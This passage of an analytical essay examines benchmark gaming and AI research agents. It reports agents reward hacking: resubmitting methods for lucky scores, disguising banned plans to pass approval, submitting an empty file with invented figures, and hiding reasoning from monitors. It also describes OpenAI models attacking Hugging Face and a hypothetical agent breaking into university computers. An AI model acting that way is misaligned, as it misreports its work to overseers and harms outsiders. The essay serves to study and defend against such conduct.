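| Equal entries, each truly 80% accurate | Average best score, 1,000 questions | Average best score, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% |

The table assumes that the entries' mistakes are unrelated, but versions of one program tend to fail on the same questions, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

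A competitor who learns from each score can do much more damage. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list scores slightly above or below 50 per cent. He reverses the answers in every list that scored below 50 per cent, then answers each question by majority vote across all the lists. The small advantages add up, and the combined list scores about 60 per cent on this test. He would still be right only half the time on new questions.

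*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simple defence. The leaderboard shows a competitor a new score only if it beats his previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, the guesser in the example would see his score change only once or twice in 1,000 attempts, which leaves him almost nothing to combine. In the worst case, the error in ordinary leaderboard scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by 10. Over the same range, the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error rises by only about a quarter. However, the method also hides small improvements from honest competitors.

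Overfitting to the leaderboard was a smaller danger in actual contests than in theory. Blum and Hardt tried their method on the submissions to a Kaggle contest and found little overfitting for it to prevent. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests and also found little sign of substantial overfitting. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and it bases the final ranking on data that the leaderboard never used. Most entrants were also trying to solve the problem rather than attack the scoring.

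### More attempts than the rivals

In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu broke the submission limit on ImageNet, the leading image-recognition test of the time, which allowed each team to submit entries to its scoring server twice a week. The organisers found that a Baidu team had used about 30 accounts to make some 200 submissions in under six months, roughly four times its allowance. Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58 per cent, against Google's 4.82. If 200 equally accurate entries made unrelated mistakes on ImageNet's 100,000 test images, the best score would be nearly 0.2 points below the true error rate by luck, so picking the best entry could explain much of Baidu's 0.24-point lead. The organisers barred the team for a year, and Baidu apologised.

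Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis of the method, finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

Some companies have gained extra attempts without false accounts because the organisers allowed it. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI language models, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score that allows for the strength of each opponent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

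To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. With that margin of error, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average.

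In the paper's simulations, private testing brought much larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Part of any such gain is legitimate, since a company that tries several different models and releases the best one has a better product. This reasoning doesn't apply if customers get a different version from the one users voted on. The Arena did not guarantee that the two would be the same, and critics accused Meta of submitting a version of Llama 4 that it had not released.

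Companies also received the questions that users typed. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from nothing to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test modelled on the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a model can improve its rank without becoming more generally useful. Most of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this. After Cohere complained in November 2024, the organisers promised to show models to users at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues report that the differences in rates continued.

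### Tests that reject correct answers

A badly written test can penalise competitors who do exactly what the funder wants. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was the usual measure of AI coding ability for more than a year. Each problem comes from a real bug in open-source software. The model reads a description of the bug and changes the program, and the organiser runs hidden tests to check whether the bug is fixed.

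OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by checking and filtering an older set of problems. In February 2026 it audited 138 of the problems that one of its models often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of them were flawed. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes that the description left out, as when the programmers had fixed three faults at once and the description covered only one.

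That makes 82 bad problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. A perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might therefore score about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. This is probably because the software and its corrections are public, and companies train their models on public code. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the official fixes or problem descriptions from memory. This can happen without anyone cheating, but further gains on the benchmark would partly measure how many of the answers were in a model's training data.

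OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and it audited problems that models had failed. Such an audit finds tests that are too strict, but it will miss most tests that accept wrong answers, because models pass those.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. In eight months the best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken. If that is right, a model that solved only the sound problems would score at most about 70 per cent, so the leading models must have gained at least about 10 points from broken ones. Some of the broken problems have tests so loose that an incomplete repair passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes an outside audit that found 15 to 24 per cent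 of the problems unsolvable. The post's author told the maintainers and received no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games without instructions and rewards players who finish in few moves. Humans can solve all of them. An AI model needs a "harness" to play, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. The foundation used one minimal harness for every model, because a company could otherwise build the solutions into the software. Results from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are good evidence for this rule. With a hand-made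 harness, the model scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's builders knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

OpenAI complained in July 2026 that the minimal harness was unfair because it discarded a model's reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves too once the record grew long. OpenAI switched on two features that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises long histories. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with both on.

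François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. He told critics that settings available to every customer were acceptable, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent with the minimal harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

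Both scores are legitimate. The lower one compares models under the same conditions, and the higher one is closer to what a customer would get. But people compared one kind of score with the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that Sol scored on the minimal harness, when the fair comparison was 62.7 with 7.8. The 99.9 was also the best of six runs at different settings, and the others scored between 96.7 and 98.6. Choosing the best run makes little difference near the top of the scale, but the same kind of selection raised scores on the Arena.

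### Hidden questions, limits and disclosure

Fresh hidden questions are the best defence against fitting the test. A program that had won a 2020 contest on ARC Prize's first benchmark scored 39 per cent on the public tasks but only 17 per cent on hidden ones, according to the foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. A newer program by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42 per cent on the public tasks and 43 per cent on the hidden ones. The foundation now verifies outside entries only if the two scores are close. For that benchmark they must be within 10 points of each other, so the 2020 program would fail.

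Hidden questions become less useful as a test the more they are used, though. To test a company's model, ARC Prize has to send the questions to the company's servers, so it makes companies agree not to keep them and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) posted scores on one hidden set during the contest and awarded the prizes on a single run over another, so competitors never got feedback from the questions that decided the prizes.

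Even when a test's questions are hidden, competitors know its format. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 games became public, scored almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, because its gains on a private puzzle test were much smaller. This is speculation, and the private test is one person's work. But practicing on a known format is legal and hard to detect, and it could raise a model's score without improving its reasoning elsewhere.

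Secrecy also hides faulty questions. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench because they could read its problems. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of leaving evaluation to organisations that hide part of the process, and faulty tests should be counted among them. An organiser could keep questions secret while they are in use and still let outsiders check them by publishing each set after retiring it.

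Limits on submissions work only if the organiser knows who is behind each account and applies the limits to everyone. Singh and colleagues suggest letting each company test about three private versions at a time, publishing every score and allowing none to be withdrawn. Publishing every score matters more than the cap, because readers who know that a result is the best of 27 versions can allow for the selection.

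Requiring competitors to disclose their methods helps others learn from the winner and check for tricks, but it can rule out the best entry. In ARC Prize's 2024 contest, the top team scored 55.5 per cent but did not publish its method, so the prize went to a team that scored 53.5 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper on the next version of the benchmark. The lower score was worth accepting because anyone could study the winning method.

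Companies that publish their own scores don't have to follow such a rule. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that figures in OpenAI's launch announcement changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back to 4.2, according to The Next Web. OpenAI said that evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI didn't think the changes were necessarily gaming, but suggested that companies should say what they changed whenever they revise a figure.

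### Rules or judges' discretion

None of these defences would have helped Feynman or Netflix. A judge with discretion might have helped by refusing a motor made with old methods or a program too cumbersome to run. But competitors have to believe they will be paid. Suppose a prize is worth $10 million and a team would have to spend $4 million for an even chance of reaching the target. Its expected reward is $5 million, so it enters. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the judges will turn down a qualifying entry, the expected reward falls to $3.75 million and it stays out. The Board of Longitude's treatment of Harrison gave later inventors a reason to take that risk into account.

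Judges are also less predictable than written tests, even when competent and impartial. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect problem and together marked 249 as broken, while a researcher working with AI tools marked 200. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74 per cent of cases. These reviewers only had to decide whether a test was fair, which is easier than deciding whether an invention serves its purpose.

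Funders should therefore put a requirement in the rules whenever they can measure it, as Netflix could have done with running costs. Discretion is more useful for qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a programmer would be happy to maintain the code. OpenAI now favours tests in which trained reviewers grade the whole answer, although it admits that these tests are expensive.

Competitors can trust discretion more if they know its limits before they start. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. If the board suspects manipulation, it investigates, takes advice from outside academics and publishes the outcome. Unlike Harrison, competitors can see what they might lose their scores for.

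The same policy is less reassuring about which models get tested, because it leaves that choice to the foundation. It requires commercial suppliers to have revenue of more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers has less reason to build a model just for the benchmark. The theory may be right, but the rule keeps small companies off the main leaderboard. The policy also caps the cost of each run at $10,000, yet each of the 12 Astra runs in ARC Prize's own table cost more than $17,000. The foundation probably had good reason to test the strongest model available, but a small laboratory with an expensive program can't tell from the policy whether it would get the same exception.

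## What do AI research agents do when given a fixed target?

People at the AI companies decided which model to enter on a leaderboard and which score to publish. When a company hands the research to an AI agent, the agent makes many of these decisions, often with nobody watching. Agents have done best on targets that a computer can check, and the cleanest of these are in mathematics.

### Open problems in mathematics

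The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems and often offered money for a solution. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them. In August 2026 he chose 68 unsolved conjectures for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he picked only conjectures that would earn a human solver a paper in a high-level journal.

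An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 of model use and 72 hours, without internet access or human help. The checking program runs outside the agent's workspace and keeps its own copy of the conjecture, so an agent would gain nothing by altering it in the workspace.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, and four other models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimated the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000. Epoch did not pay mathematicians to attempt the same problems under the same limits, so the only human comparison is that people had failed to solve any of them, in many cases after decades of work.

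Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets. It settled five conjectures at least once, and all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture settled. One of the five dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set can be smaller than the largest in a set of equally many powers of two by at most a constant factor. Astra showed that for large enough sets it can be smaller by more than any constant factor.

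Astra had already solved that problem in the official run, but Epoch did not count the solution because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices, over the $300 limit. Epoch had metered the attempts at an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. XPRIZE paid the Tricorder teams for coming close, but Epoch kept to its published rule even though this excluded the most famous result.

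A fixed list also shows how many problems a model failed to solve, which AI companies rarely report when they announce successes in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch does not count these solutions towards any model's score. They show that AI can now solve far more than two of the problems, but not how often it succeeds at a given cost.

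The Lean requirement probably makes the scores understate mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

### Faults in the question

Lean can check a proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the problem that mathematicians care about. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI announced with Lean proofs in August 2026. Somebody still had to read each statement and judge whether the result mattered, and none of the ten had been peer reviewed.

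Earlier in the year a different group had run a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, and the agent settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of these as unambiguously resolved. In problem 741, for example, the word "density" has several possible meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. The agent made no error, but a headline saying it had solved the problem would have been misleading. For his own list, Bloom chose one version of each ambiguous problem, usually the hardest.

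The label "open" can also be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found existing papers with solutions he had not known about. Finding them was useful, but the model had not solved the problems itself.

Some targets require an agent to produce an object, such as an arrangement of points, rather than prove a statement, and a program called a verifier scores the result. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for this kind of search, was good at finding weaknesses in verifiers. When they asked for a polygon in which every corner was equally far from four others, the verifier accepted distances that differed by a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place,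 so the differences in distance were too small to detect. The fix was a verifier that used exact arithmetic, which took people time to write.

Verifiers can also reject correct solutions. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems from another of its sets because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

These faults are easy to correct in mathematics, but a company can embarrass itself by announcing a result before checking for them. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its agent had made programs for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users found that some of the programs were slower than the originals. The agent had exploited a fault in Sakana's test code, and the company withdrew the claims.

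### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic gave its agents a less exact target. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small AI models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they say. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, described a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could see the other agents' results before trying again.

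Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one it closed, taking the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 per cent, but the geometric mean is ∛(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 43 per cent. A zero on any benchmark makes the whole score zero, so an agent can't win by neglecting one.

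The agents never saw the benchmark questions. A separate program rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Chen and colleagues then tested the best methods on another benchmark they had never mentioned to the agents, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for excessive agreement) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap. They beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and in almost all the simulated conversations. The gains also carried over to larger models. But when Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise. This is some of the best evidence that several different measures of the same aim are safer than one.

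For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each. The researchers worked on seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. In Anthropic's example, deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best of the six.

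The comparison also favours the agents because they tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw its score. Luck therefore inflates the agents' result, as it does on a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues say they do not regard it as a direct comparison. Their cost figures may matter more in practice, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150.

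In an earlier Anthropic experiment with a similar result, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is harder to score.

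### How often agents cheat

An AI monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods in the alignment experiment and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This sometimes worked, and the only one of the 39 to reach the top three on its leaderboard was a lucky repeat. In other cases, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a banned plan to get it past the program that had to approve it.

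The 2.4 per cent figure may be too low, because the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8 and could share the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

Other tests have found much higher rates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results that the testing organisation METR published in June 2025. Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of more powerful AI. METR asked a model to make code run faster and varied the instructions.

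| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 runs for each instruction. With so few runs, even the difference between 70 and 95 per cent could be chance, so the table is no evidence that asking for intended methods makes a model cheat more. We also can't use it to estimate how often agents cheat in general, because the model cheated on this task in most runs before METR changed anything. The table does show that a plain request not to cheat had little effect.

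A software engineer later tried to reproduce METR's findings with OpenAI's o3 on a task of this kind. The model was supposed to speed up a training program, but it could also skip the training and copy the finished result. An AI judge found cheating in all ten runs, and clearer instructions made no difference. When the engineer added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three runs out of ten. When he instead rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, it went back to cheating. The sample is small, but a drop that large is unlikely to be luck. The model may have been responding more to the threat of disqualification than to the request for honest work.

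METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026, found the problem in newer models. Rogero quotes its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack, successfully or not, in about 80 per cent of its runs on an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

Whether something counts as cheating depends partly on why somebody set the task. Rogero cites an analysis by Cursor, which makes programming software, of 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In 63 per cent of the successful cases, the model had looked up a known fix rather than working it out. A customer with a broken program might be happy with a looked-up fix. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on a test by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. This is the right definition for deciding whether a score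 is valid, but a high rate of cheating in this sense is not evidence that a model is dishonest.

### What training has to do with it

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores and so should make models more likely to take any shortcut that earns one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this by giving 13 models multi-step, office-like technical tasks, such as searching logs or training a small model on data. Each task had an honest solution and a possible shortcut. One model, asked to train a program and report its accuracy, read the checking script, saw that the script never opened the trained program, and submitted an empty file with invented figures.

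The clearest comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mainly from examples, cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had learned by reinforcement, cheated in 13.9 per cent. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' training also differed in other ways. But across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, too, the models trained more heavily with reinforcement learning cheated more.

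In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after this kind of training. The later model in each pair gamed its instructions 32 to 170 per cent more often. The increase averaged 301 per cent on programming tasks and 43 per cent on other tasks, such as handling customer complaints. Some of the earlier models were too weak to complete the more complicated tasks and so could not cheat on them, which means training may have made models more able to cheat as well as more inclined to.

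Thaman also found that cheating rose sharply at the fifth step of a task, the first that the grader checked against information the agent couldn't see. Agents could confirm their own work on the earlier steps. All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard versions cheated in 1.2 and 1.8 per cent of the harder cases, though these increases are too small to be conclusive on their own. A funder who tests an agent on easy problems will therefore probably underestimate how much it will cheat on hard ones.

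### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero describes this as an apparent attempt to cheat. METR, which investigated the attack, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Earlier that month, OpenAI had caught its models misusing an internal system and closed the gaps it knew about, but it continued the training. Test scores don't account for damage to outsiders, so OpenAI relied on its barriers and the models' own restraint to prevent it, and these were not enough.

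### Do more capable models cheat more?

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tasks have no honest solution, gave the same result except among Anthropic's Claude models. But on SpecBench, a test of long programming tasks, more capable models did less reward hacking. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tried on the same set of tasks.

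Part of the disagreement may come from how hard the tasks are, because difficulty can change which model cheats more. Suppose models cheat only when they are stuck, and then half the time. If a strong model gets stuck on 10 per cent of the tasks and a weak one on 60 per cent, the strong model cheats on 5 per cent and the weak one on 30 per cent. If the tasks are impossible, both models are always stuck. The weak model then cheats on 50 per cent, but the strong one might cheat on 80 per cent if it is better at spotting loopholes.

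Thaman's results on harder tasks fit this explanation but don't settle the matter, because training also differs between companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had among the highest success rates and the lowest cheating rates in his benchmark. There is better evidence that more capable models cheat in more complicated ways. Rogero describes a progression from early systems that stumbled on flaws in a simulated game to agents that reason explicitly about how to fool a grader.

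### What instructions, barriers and monitoring achieve

Instructions reduce cheating in some cases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit particular features of a task, or allowed them to stop and report that they couldn't complete it. Both changes reduced cheating substantially, but neither eliminated it. The second is especially sensible because without it, a model has no honest way to report that the task is broken.

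Making the task harder to exploit had a larger effect in Thaman's experiment. He kept grading files out of the agents' reach, made the checks stricter and verified each step. Cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. These are ordinary precautions, but Thaman thinks few public benchmarks use them. He expects the gains to shrink as models find subtler loopholes. Rogero cites the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which found that agents looked for other routes when the team blocked one.

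Monitoring works only if the cheating leaves a trace. In 72 per cent of the cheating episodes in Thaman's benchmark, the model explicitly justified the cheating in its written reasoning, usually as a matter of efficiency. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28 per cent. Developers also have to be careful about penalising what a monitor finds. Rogero cites research in which models that lost reward for suspicious reasoning learned to hide it and went on cheating.

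Anthropic found that a model that had learned to reward hack, meaning to score without doing the task, also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When its researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still reward hacked but was less likely to pick up the other behaviours. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later work has found gaps in the protection.

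### Research without a fixed test

The agents in these experiments usually knew what would count as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a target. They took the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public. One question was how the personalities that language models adopt are structured, and whether people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and open internet access to write a paper. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

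The reviewers rejected both papers. The first scored 2 out of 6 and the second scored 1, the lowest possible mark. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful ones existed.

The agents did the engineering without trouble. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues before the test, and 9 expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Instead, the agents failed at deciding what to do. One planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to a method after five. Both tested their best ideas on small, hand-made data sets, gave them up when the first results were poor and settled for weaker claims. Each agent finished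 with more than half of its model-use budget left.

The agents in this test used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done so well on the ten alignment failures. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the difference in feedback is striking. In the alignment experiment, an agent got a reliable score after every half-hour of training and could see which of 150 methods had worked. Here it had only reviews of its drafts. These could include a mark, such as the 3 out of 10 that one paper got in its first review, but the mark was an AI reviewer's opinion of the whole paper and did not measure whether a method had worked. A separate AI reviewer rejected the drafts in all of about fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing program that had reviewed early drafts favorably.

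The agents did not always follow even exact rules. Both final papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before anyone read them. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed, although some of the team thought settling so early for a negative result was a kind of shortcut.

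The researchers who graded the papers were not ideal judges, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and, like Maskelyne with Harrison's watch, had a rival solution of their own. Their verdicts still seem sound, because the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The study covered only two questions, so it can't show how often agents would succeed at research like this. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it got a similar result.

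The AI reviews raise the hope that developers could turn open-ended research into a fixed target by rewarding agents for papers that an AI reviewer accepts. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the reviewer is any good, because both papers deserved rejection and a program that rejected everything would also have been right.

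## Does a fixed target limit what an AI research agent will do?

The agents in the open-ended experiment gave up before spending all their money. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI mostly worry about the opposite, that an agent will take computers, money or access it wasn't offered in order to improve its chance of success. Some of them have hoped that a target with a fixed threshold could prevent this. A threshold prize ends when somebody reaches the required level, so an agent with the same kind of research goal would have a point at which it could stop.

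### The case for goals with an end

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the word "satisfice" in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they lack the time or information to compare every option. Someone selling a house settles on a price she would accept and takes the first offer that reaches it. She may miss a better offer, but she can stop looking. AI researchers later became interested in this rule because an agent that accepts "enough" has less use for extra power.

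The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the most optimistic version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom had argued that agents with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves, acquire resources and become more intelligent, because these things help with almost any goal. Drexler accepted this for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but thought that practical tasks nearly always have limits on both. His example was Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, however intelligent developers make it. Gathering resources for the long term would waste effort on such a task, and he expected developers to train systems not to do it.

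Drexler also discussed a much broader goal, curing cancer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that a superintelligent system with this goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that the task could be divided among different AI systems, each with its own limits. Biomedical research already consists of many separate jobs, such as developing techniques, modelling cells and allocating money, and doctors, patients and regulators oversee different parts of it.

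Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is far more pessimistic than Drexler, also thought limited goals might be wiser for the first very capable systems. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) contrasts a system that carries out short-term goals set by its users with one that makes its own long-term plans. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, where he wrote much of the AI material, gives several reasons why the first kind might be safer. Such a system can ask its users questions as it works, and its developers can restrict its abilities to what the job needs. Telling it how to cure cancer without killing patients would still be hard, but easier than describing everything people value. The page describes the gain as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

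### The paperclips and the broomstick

The main objection, which Bostrom raised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that a finite goal doesn't limit the means an AI might use to reach it. John Danaher, discussing the book for the think tank IEET, quotes the passage in which an AI has to make a million paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, there is still a tiny probability that it has miscounted or that its sensors are faulty. A rational agent never reduces that probability to exactly zero, so it can always gain by making more paperclips or building a larger computer to check. A smaller target doesn't help, and Katja Grace's notes on the book, *Superintelligence 12*, make the same point with ten paperclips.

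Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* applies the argument to the enchanted broomstick in Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if a cauldron is at least 90 per cent full of water by one o'clock, and 0 if it isn't. The broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so another bucket always raises its expected score slightly. It therefore keeps pouring until one o'clock and floods the workshop, even though the goal looks safe, with a single cauldron, a deadline, and a maximum score that a few buckets can reach.

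The objection that an agent would check its work endlessly applies only if the agent gives no weight to the time and resources it uses. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the paperclip count is wrong, and each recount divides that chance by ten. The first recount adds 0.9 percentage points to the probability of success, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. An agent that cares only about success will keep recounting for ever, but one that considers the effort of each recount as bad as losing 0.01 points will stop after two. A real agent would probably give some weight to its own time, but it might well give none to other people's property.

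Suppose a company asks an agent to find a better battery material within a month. Under plan A, the agent runs simulations on computers the company provides, and its chance of success is 0.95. Under plan B, it first breaks into a university's computers to run far more simulations, which raises the chance to 0.99. An agent that maximises its chance of success chooses B. A satisficer that accepts any plan with a chance of at least 0.9 could choose either plan. If it considers them in random order and takes the first that passes, it will choose B half the time.

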